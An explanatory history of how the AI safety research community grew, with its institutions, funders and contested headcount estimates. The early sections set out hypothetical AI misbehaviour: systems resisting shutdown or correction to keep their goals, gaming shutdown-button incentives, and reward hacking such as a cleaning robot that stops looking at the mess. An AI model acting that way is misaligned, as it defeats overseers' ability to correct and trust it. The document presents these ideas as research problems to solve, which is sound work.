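# How the AI safety research community grew from a few dozen people around 2016 into a political force by 2024

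## The community and its ideas up to 2016

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The term includes ordinary engineering, such as making a self-driving car reliable. Since about 2000, however, a small community has focused on a larger concern, that people might build AI systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. Around 2016, a few dozen people worked on that problem, most of them at small nonprofits and in university groups. By 2024, many hundreds of people worked on it, former members of the community held posts in AI companies and governments, and the California legislature had passed a bill that the community sponsored.

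Two terms recur in the community's writings. *Alignment* is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, uses a broader definition of alignment, in which a system may be aligned with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This definition leaves open whose values should count, a question engineers cannot settle on their own.

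### The core argument

The worry is decades older than the community. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design a better one, and that one a better one again, in what Good named an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, on condition that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Most later work concerns that condition. By 2014 the argument had taken roughly this form:

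1. People may one day build a system that is better than they are at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.
2. Such skill does not bring good aims with it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal.
3. The builders must give the system a goal, and people are poor at writing down everything they care about, so the goal will probably be slightly wrong.
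4. Whatever the goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, keeps that goal and commands more resources. A capable system therefore has a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it or switch it off. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*, building on a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.
5. If the system is more capable than its overseers, the resistance may succeed, and a small mistake in the goal becomes a large harm that nobody can reverse.

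None of this requires malice or consciousness. An example of the third step appears in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which borrows it from a standard AI textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its dirt container, it will repeatedly dump and collect the same dirt, so its designers should have made a clean floor the goal instead.

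Bostrom's example, from 2003, is a superintelligent system that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Burden and colleagues explain why asking for only one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would also fail. The system can never be quite certain of its count, and every recount slightly raises the probability of success, so it has a reason to turn the planet into counting machinery.

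A shutdown button is also hard to specify. Nate Soares and three co-authors studied the problem in 2015. If the designers assign too low a value to being shut down, the system will resist. If they assign too high a value, it will try to force its overseers to press the button. If they make it exactly indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to gamble, because it is no worse off if it is shut down after losing. Researchers call the missing property, a willingness to accept correction, *corrigibility*.

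The fourth step is probably the most open to objection. It assumes that an advanced system will behave as an expected-utility maximiser, always taking the action with the highest average payoff by its own scoring. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously maximise anything, although many machine-learning systems do learn by maximising a reward or minimising an error. The step also could not be tested in 2014, because no AI system was capable enough for its resistance to matter, so the case rested on reasoning alone.

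### The first institutions

The oldest organisation in the field was founded to build AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on AI, started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to tax filings cited in the *Timeline of AI safety*. Yudkowsky at first believed that a superintelligence would be controllable if its makers succeeded in making it friendly. In 2004 he proposed that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. Over the decade the institute gave up building AI and focused on its dangers instead. It sold the "Singularity" name at the end of 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Since 2023 it has prioritised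 campaigning for an international halt over research.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the subject an academic base until the university closed it in 2024. In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote at length about reasoning and its failures. LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, grew out of those posts. The *rationalist community* formed around the forum as a network of people concerned with reasoning well and, from the start, with the risk from AI.

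*Effective altruism* (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good, took shape in Oxford in the same years. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The two groups both reasoned that if future people count as much as people alive now, even a small cut in the probability of extinction is enormously valuable. This inference, which mattered a great deal later, underlies *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. The word "longtermism" came into use only around 2017.

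Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, co-founded two more centres. He had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writings and gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees's involvement was striking because his 2003 book *Our Final Century* had placed prophets of the singularity at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared their belief to the Rapture. In March 2014 Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston, which was at first run entirely by volunteers. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company.

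Until about 2012 the AI safety community was marginal and had little standing. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the early organisations as close to transhumanism, the movement to remake human beings through technology, and names Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as their key funders.

### "Superintelligence" and Puerto Rico

Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Little in it was new to regular readers of LessWrong, but it gathered a decade of scattered papers and posts into one book by an Oxford professor, and people outside the community read it. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and the press covered it. Burden and colleagues suggest only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding. Their caution is sensible, because progress in neural networks would have made advanced AI look less remote in 2014 even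 without the book. These systems learn from examples, and faster hardware had made them practical at scale. From 2012 they were recognising images and playing Atari games at a level few had expected.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) moved quickly, bringing AI researchers, economists, lawyers and the existing safety community to San Juan, Puerto Rico, over the weekend of 2 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes the programme and a group photograph whose caption names about eighty people. The scientific organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who had written the leading AI textbook with Norvig. The organisers kept journalists out and forbade anyone to repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. Most of the sessions dealt with jobs, law and the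 road to human-level AI. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", featured Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn, with Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg among the panellists.

The result was an open letter, which Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Oxford institute drafted, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter was mild and did not mention extinction or superintelligence, which helps to explain who signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in neural networks. More than 8,000 people signed within about a year, though signing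 did not commit them to the five-step argument above.

The worry itself sat in the longer paper that accompanied the letter. Russell and colleagues sorted the technical work under four questions an engineer might ask:

- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: can outsiders tamper with it?
- Control: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

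They applied these first to cars, weapons and trading systems, and then to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They compared this later research to insurance. People insure their homes against fire without thinking a fire is likely, and a non-negligible chance of such machines is enough to justify a modest research budget. They added that confident denials have a poor record. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

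### Musk's $10 million

Musk had attended the conference and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre (CSER, 2015). In mid-January 2015, within days of the letter, he gave FLI $10 million for research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers had said safety was important and that he agreed with them.

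FLI held an open competition for the money instead of giving it directly to the institutes it knew. The first round offered about $6 million and drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, called the competition the first formal request for proposals in the field. It added $1,186,000 after its staff concluded that good applications would otherwise go unfunded. FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July 2015.

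The grants supported a range of projects. Russell, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Owain Evans each led a project on how a machine might learn what people value. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant for work on superintelligent systems, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon won one for work on systems that explain their decisions. Other grants funded studies of autonomous weapons and of the economy. Bostrom's institute and CSER together received £1 million for a joint centre. The University of Oxford expected the centre to make the Oxford group the largest of its kind in the world (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

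The sums were small by the standards of computer science, and the terms were awkward. FLI had to distribute Musk's gift evenly over three years. It capped universities' overheads at 15 per cent and advised finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong applicants withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the withdrawals partly explained why deep learning, the neural-network method then transforming AI, was under-represented among the winners. The gap is important in hindsight because deep learning produced the systems the community now worries about.

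Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) cites FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy's staff judged thirteen of the 37 projects to be either especially good for the field's growth or promising enough that they might have funded them directly, though they had low confidence in this judgment and were assessing their own grant. Eight grants had gone to people in the EA community who would probably have done similar work anyway. Staff had also grown more worried about academics relabelling their existing research as safety work without changing it. The round probably helped more indirectly, by giving researchers in neighbouring fields a respectable reason to think about the subject.

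FLI repeated the Puerto Rico format at Asilomar in California in January 2017. Participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them, and several thousand AI researchers later signed (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). The principles explicitly named catastrophic and existential risks, which the organisers' letter two years earlier had left out, and called for planning in proportion to the risks' expected impact. Researchers of LeCun's standing were willing to sign a text that included these risks.

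### The sceptics, and five engineering problems

The signatures overstated support among machine-learning researchers. Many, including some who had signed in 2015, thought the whole discussion was a distraction, mainly because they believed superintelligence was far off. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had signed the Puerto Rico letter, polled fellows of the main AI society in 2016 on when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, two thirds put it more than 25 years away, and a quarter said never.

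Sceptics also objected to who was sounding the alarm. When Fortune (2015) reported on the grants, it opened with the physicist Stephen Hawking, the software magnate Gates and the car maker Musk. To someone who spent the week training a network to tell cats from dogs, these were famous men with no experience of how badly the systems worked. The sceptics also had a fair methodological complaint that the arguments came with no data and suggested no experiment.

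The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni that year. They argued that the risk came from deploying, perhaps irreversibly, an optimiser more intelligent than the people who had set its objectives, and noted that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem in 1960. Their reply is good on timing, since a danger 30 years away may still need 30 years of work, but it does not address the complaint about experiments.

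*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) did. Its six authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, all from Google, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Christiano. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design, and they used a cleaning robot to set out five problems:

1. Avoiding side effects. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way.
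2. Avoiding reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route its designers did not foresee. A robot with a reward for seeing no mess can simply stop looking.
3. Scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people cannot afford to check each action. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep a lost phone without asking about every object.
4. Safe exploration. The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
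5. Robustness to a change of conditions. Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems are small-scale versions of the third step of the old argument, in which the goal is slightly wrong. The third arises because a person who cannot write the goal down completely has to correct the system as it runs. None of the five problems involved a machine that resists its overseers. A graduate student could build a toy version of any of them, measure a failure and publish the result without having an opinion about superintelligence. This made the subject respectable in machine learning faster than any open letter could. It also made it easier to work on AI safety without addressing what had alarmed Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy's staff had begun to notice the same drift among the grantees.

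### Berkeley, and the circle in late 2016

In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with colleagues there and at Cornell and Michigan. It was the first centre devoted to this problem at a leading computer-science department. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.5 million over five years, its largest grant in the field at that point, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. FLI and Britain's Leverhulme Trust also contributed.

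Russell's approach was to stop giving machines fixed goals. In the model he and his Berkeley colleagues published that year, a person and a robot play a game as partners. Both receive a reward based on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does.

In late 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed that a robot unsure what people want can do better by leaving its shutdown button under their control. Suppose the robot estimates that a plan's value to a person, U, is equally likely to be +10 or −8. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is +1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the plan and the person allows it only when it is good, the expected value is half of 10, or +5. In general, the expected value of deferring to such a person, E[max(U, 0)], is at least as large as both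 E[U] and 0. This result requires the person to judge well and the robot to stay uncertain. Once the robot is sure of U, it gains nothing by deferring, and if the person is fallible, it may have reason to act alone.

The people behind this work were very closely connected. Dewey moved from Bostrom's institute to drafting the Puerto Rico letter, then helped FLI run the competition and later managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, sat on the panel that chose the winners and was a lead author of *Concrete Problems* the following year. By Open Philanthropy's account, ten of the eleven proposals he championed reached the second round, and four of those were funded. Steinhardt and Christiano had both been in San Juan as graduate students. Christiano then won a grant, and Steinhardt used grant money to run a workshop at a major machine-learning conference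 and became an adviser to Open Philanthropy. People this closely connected could settle things in weeks, but it also meant that applicants, referees and funders were often friends.

None of these ties reached far into government. No speaker or panellist listed in the Puerto Rico programme held a government post. The best evidence of influence in Washington is modest and concerns research budgets rather than law. An official of the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and a subsequent call for proposals contained some language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the grants had encouraged a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but had no specific evidence that they had.

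The community's distance from politics was partly deliberate. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2015 grant, it listed "counterproductive regulation" among the dangers of drawing attention to the field. The Obama administration took up AI in 2016, holding public workshops and publishing a report that October. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy.

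## How many people worked in the field

Members of the AI safety community estimate that the field had a few dozen people in 2016, about 400 in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Nobody has taken a proper census. These estimates were made by going through the organisations one by one and estimating how many people at each worked on the subject. They are in *full-time equivalents* (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or part-time work that adds up to it. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the yearly growth rates are much less reliable, and the total can double or triple depending on whom the counter includes.

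### The end of 2016

The best early figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar's survey of the field's spending. He included organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, but left out computer scientists who worked on verification or control for other reasons, even if their results might help.

On this definition, MIRI was the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came second with three to four FTEs, most of whom had joined at the end of the year. OpenAI, then a year old, and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, probably had 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs, though Farquhar does not specify whether that figure is for each or for both combined. The total is between 10 and 14 people. The company figures are uncertain because he relied on anecdotes about hiring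 and DeepMind had not confirmed its number.

The sum also omits Russell's new centre at Berkeley, the researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute, and Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which worked mainly on strategy. Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with some explicit safety programme in 2016, whereas two had done almost all the work in 2014. Many of the 50 were probably single projects in a professor's group, so the number of organisations is a poor guide to the number of people. Some of the growth inside companies did not add people to the field, because several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from the nonprofits and Oxford.

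### The counts of 2022 and 2025

People in the field usually cite estimates by Stephen McAleese, who publishes on the community's forums. In 2022 he estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical roles and 100 in non-technical ones, which covered policy, governance and advocacy. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) raised the estimates to about 600 and 500.

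He lists every organisation he can find and estimates how many people at each work on AI safety, using team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Where only some of the staff work on the subject, he guesses the fraction. He describes the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. For the 2025 edition, he found organisations partly with Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI search tool, and then visited their websites.

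His best estimate for the whole field in 2022 was 363 people, with a range from 140 to 761. The largest entry on the technical side was 80 people who belonged to none of the listed organisations, whom he had found by going through recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. One reader argued that the non-technical total should be nearer 55 than 90. Other estimates of the technical field that year ranged from 100 to 300.

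The 2025 lists have similar problems. The early edition lists Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese agreed that this was a mistake. But the lists do show that much of the new employment was in government. Across the two lists, Britain's AI Security Institute has 75 people, the European Union's AI Office has 50 and the American government's centre for testing AI has 10. These 135 people, about an eighth of the total, worked in offices that did not exist at the start of 2023.

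### A flaw in the figures for earlier years

McAleese counted the people working in the field twice, in 2022 and 2025. His graphs show a figure for every year since 2010, which he worked out from each organisation's founding date and present size, so the yearly figures depend heavily on the rule he used.

In 2022 he assumed that an organisation starts with almost nobody and grows steadily to its present size. Under this rule, a group that opened in 2015 and had 10 people in 2025 would have had one person in 2015, two in 2016 and so on. In 2025 he switched to a simpler rule, which gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding, so the same group counts as 10 people from 2015 onward.

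The effect on 2015 is easy to reproduce from McAleese's list. Five of the entries already existed:

| Entry | FTEs the model assigns to 2015 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| MIRI | 10 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 |
| GoodAI, a Czech AI company | 5 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, an academic | 1 |
| Total | 56 |

McAleese's figure for 2015 was roughly 50 people, but more than half of that total comes from applying DeepMind's 2025 staff count to 2015. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and gave DeepMind as the example.

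The gap is wider for 2016. The same rule adds 15 people for OpenAI and 37 for Russell's centre and three other academic or nonprofit groups, bringing the total to 108. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind had three to four people at the end of that year and OpenAI had 1.5 at most. Farquhar's figures are rough, but he collected them at the time, so they deserve more trust than the model's.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100 between the two editions. He suggested that McAleese kept finding people who had been in the field all along, so the current count might be 50 to 100% too low. The rule change explains much of the rise, though McAleese said a longer list of organisations also contributed.

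### How fast the field grew

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his technical data and got growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. For non-technical work he gives about 30% a year for both, but he fitted a straight line to that data. A straight line means the same number is added each year, so percentage growth falls as the field gets larger, and the 30% must be some kind of average.

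The two headcounts imply faster growth. If a field grows from *a* to *b* people in three years, its annual growth rate is (*b*/*a*)^(1/3) − 1.

- Technical: (600/300)^(1/3) − 1, or about 26% a year.
- Non-technical: (500/100)^(1/3) − 1, or about 71% a year.
- Both together: (1,100/400)^(1/3) − 1, or about 40% a year.

Even rounding matters here. With the unrounded totals, the technical rate is about 31% and the non-technical rate about 78%.

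These rates differ from the fitted ones partly because the curves cover 2010 to 2025, including a slow decade, while the headcounts cover only the three years after 2022. Another reason is the flaw in the model, which gives each organisation a fixed size, so the field can grow only when someone founds a new one. McAleese estimated that Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, had 15 safety researchers in 2022 and 40 in 2025, but the model leaves out this growth by giving it 40 from the start. The fixed sizes are probably why his rates for people and for organisations are so close.

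The headcounts are also hard to compare because the two lists differ in scope. Twelve organisations on McAleese's non-technical list for 2025 had opened by 2022 but were not named on the earlier list. The twelve, which include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both of which study AI's effects on society, account for 123 people. Without them, the non-technical growth rate drops from 71% to about 56%. The longer list also inflates technical growth, but the 2022 technical count includes 80 unaffiliated people, a group with no equivalent in 2025, which makes growth look smaller. Without them, the technical field grew from about 200 to 600, or 44% a year.

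Growth over the full decade is easier to estimate. The field grew from at most 30 people in 2015 to 1,100 in 2025, or by at least 43% a year. This comparison is a little unfair, since the 30 were researchers and the 1,100 include campaigners and civil servants. The technical field grew by 27% a year if it started from the model's estimate of 56 people, which is too high. The true rate for technical work is probably between 27% and 43%. If the field grew steadily between McAleese's two counts, it had about 800 people in 2024.

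### The people the lists miss

An academic who works on technical safety criticised McAleese's 2025 count, saying that it really measured the number of people at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on the subject without describing themselves as safety researchers. Others split their time, for instance between testing language models on standard benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. McAleese accepted the point and said that researchers who split their time this way would not appear in his figures.

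The list also overcounts in places. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with 25 people on the list, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. The critic expected the omissions to outweigh such errors, and the publication data suggest he was right.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Based on keywords in the papers, they classed 9,634 authors as purely safety researchers, nearly nine times McAleese's total for the whole field. But only 1,233 of them had written two or more of the papers. The rest had contributed to one, perhaps as students or as specialists whom a colleague had brought in. It would be equally misleading to count all of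 these one-paper authors as safety researchers or to exclude them all.

A large share of the missing people work at universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The academic institutions it studied produced 438 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies produced 255. China is also nearly absent from McAleese's technical list, which includes only one research group there, a team of 10 at Peking University. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found many more people in China writing papers. ETO's *AI safety* counts 6,772 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, compared with 11,829 for the United States. Over those years, China's output grew by 365% and America's by 66%.

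Company staff are harder to count, because outsiders cannot see how employees divide their time. McAleese's 2022 figures for technical staff were 20 at DeepMind, 20 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic, or 55 altogether. In *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) estimated that large AI laboratories had 300 safety researchers, up from under 100 a year earlier. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of five, so they cannot cover the same group of people. McAleese counts members of teams that work full-time on technical safety or on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. A looser rule might include everyone who tests a product for harmful answers before release. Hiring alone could hardly have tripled the number in one year, so some of Benaich and Hogarth's increase probably comes from better counting.

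### What counts as AI safety

Estimates of the field's size differ partly because people disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They argue that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but often speak and act in ways that conflict with it. Work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation clearly fits the definition, yet safety researchers often treat it as marginal or as part of another field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this is a mistake, because limiting the field to catastrophic risk determines which experts policymakers listen to and which research gets priority, without comparing the merits of the work.

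The broad definition, however, is of little use for measuring the growth of one particular community, because it would include thousands of people who have no connection with that community, many of whom disagree with it.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. It defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse or catastrophe, and ethics as work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. It found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would cover both, making the field almost three times as large as it would be if only the safety papers counted.

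Even the narrow category may include many people whose main concern is not safety. Interpretability accounts for 35% of the safety papers, and researchers may study the inside of a model out of curiosity or to make it work better. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal with keeping an untrustworthy system under control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, the topics closest to the community's original worry. The number is low partly because the study did not cover company reports, preprints and forum posts, where much of this work appears. But it still suggests that most authors in the category are doing ordinary machine-learning research that is useful for safety. The labels are also uncertain. A second language model agreed with the first 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper.

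### Safety's share of AI papers

The number of safety papers grew faster than the number of people in the field. Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, which means the number roughly doubled each year on average. The fastest growth came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580, after ChatGPT had made language models the main subject of AI research. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

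Broader searches give a less dramatic result. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022 and found that annual output more than quadrupled, growing by 315%. All AI research more than doubled over the same period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share roughly doubled at most. It was still only about 2%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which adds data for 2023, reports an especially large jump that year but similar overall findings.

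| Source | What it counts as safety | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2017–2022 | Broad, including fairness and explainability | All AI research | About 2% |
| Silva, 2025 | Alignment, interpretability, misuse, catastrophic risk | Ten leading conferences | 6.4% |
| Silva, 2025, with ethics added | The above plus harms to people and groups | Ten leading conferences | 12.4% |
| *Real-World Gaps*, 2020–2025, universities | Safety and reliability | Generative AI papers | 14% |
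| *Real-World Gaps*, 2020–2025, companies | Safety and reliability | Generative AI papers | 20% |

ETO has one of the broadest definitions of safety but the smallest share, because it compares safety research with everything published on AI, including a vast number of papers that apply standard methods to medicine, farming or factory inspection. Safety is much more prominent at the leading conferences and in research on generative AI. Estimates that 2% or 20% of AI research is about safety may therefore both be right, depending on which research they count.

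The number of papers grew much faster than the number of staff because most of the new authors came from outside the community. At three of the largest machine-learning conferences in 2019, five of the nine safety papers had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, about 150 of 954 did. Some links are hard to detect, so the true numbers are higher, but missed links can't explain so large a change. The community had persuaded other researchers to take up its subject, or at least its vocabulary, so a list of safety organisations leaves out more of the work each year.

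### Compared with the AI companies

The companies whose systems worried the community were growing too. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025, growth of 78% a year. McAleese's figures for technical safety staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic add up to 55 in 2022 and 85 in 2025, growth of 16% a year. His estimate for OpenAI fell from 20 people to 15, which would be one employee in 200.

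This comparison is too harsh, because many of OpenAI's new employees sell products or run data centres rather than make models more capable. Readers also told McAleese that his company figures were low, and one said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 he listed. A fairer comparison is with machine-learning research as a whole, where the number of papers has grown by about 41% a year, doubling roughly every two years. One reader guessed that the workforce building more capable AI was growing by 30 to 40% a year. The dedicated safety field grew by about 40% a year between McAleese's two counts, so on these figures it roughly kept pace with the rest of AI but did not close the gap.

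### The position in 2026

The closest thing to a count for 2026 is an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism and has recommended work on AI risk since 2016. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites the figure of 1,100 but calls it a possible undercount, because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people work on the most important risks from advanced AI. It gives no list or calculation, and the wording is broad enough to include risks such as extreme concentrations of power. Still, 80,000 Hours has no obvious motive to exaggerate the number, because it uses the field's small size to argue that more people are needed.

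Safety's share of accepted papers also rose, from about 6% at the three largest machine-learning conferences in 2025 to 8.3% at two of the largest in 2026. A field of a few thousand people would be a hundred times the size it was in 2015, and about as large as the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with between 3,000 and 4,000 employees.

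## Who paid for the work

In 2014 the whole field spent about $1.75 million, with roughly $950,000 spent by MIRI and $800,000 by Bostrom's institute in Oxford. These figures are Seb Farquhar's, from the same AI Impacts survey as the 2016 headcount. He estimated spending at $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2026 a single funder expected to commit more than $1 billion.

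Farquhar added up the budgets of the organisations that met the definition he used for the headcount. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the relevant share from its list of projects. He excluded work on near-term AI policy.

Farquhar also tried to count money in the year it was spent rather than the year a donor promised it, which can produce very different figures. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley was worth about $5.5 million over five years, but he counted only $50,000 in spending by the centre that year. He applied one schedule, based on aggregate data, to the winners of FLI's competition: nothing in 2015, 37% of the grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

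The company figures are again the weakest part. Farquhar converted his rough estimates of staff time at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain into money by assuming that each full-time researcher cost $300,000, including overheads and computing. That came to $1.6 million for 2016, about a quarter of the total. He also assigned OpenAI $150,000 for 2015, although the company opened only in December. In his model, a researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI became about ten times as expensive, perhaps while doing the same work, so some of the apparent growth is a rise in costs.

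### How Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's staff had been talking to Yudkowsky's institute since 2011, partly because their readers were interested in it. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is the 2015 write-up of a "shallow investigation", a brief look that staff took before deciding whether to study a subject further. They already knew the arguments for worrying about AI but didn't understand why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with them so little. They paused the investigation when they heard that a conference on the subject was coming up in Puerto Rico.

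They attended, and drew an odd conclusion from the open letter that followed. If the signatories supported research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the question were not doing so, which was also a reason for concern. This reasoning reaches the same conclusion whatever the signatories believed, so their signatures do little to support it. The second half of the argument does show that the subject was neglected, which was one of the things Open Philanthropy looked for.

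Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, made the full case the next year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016). He judged the subject by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, he gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) had defined the term as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought the stakes were so high that the subject outranked Open Philanthropy's American policy causes, even after discounting for the 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive in that time.

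He considered the field neglected because he saw only a few small organisations, most of them tied to effective altruism, with few experienced machine-learning researchers on their staff. Musk, the only other large donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI.

His main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. He had assumed that the methods behind transformative AI would look so different from those of 2016 that early technical work would be wasted. He changed his mind partly because a 20-year horizon made it more likely that current methods would still matter, and partly because researchers had described problems to him that seemed worth solving whenever transformative AI arrived. Even if the research proved useless, paying for it would add people to the field.

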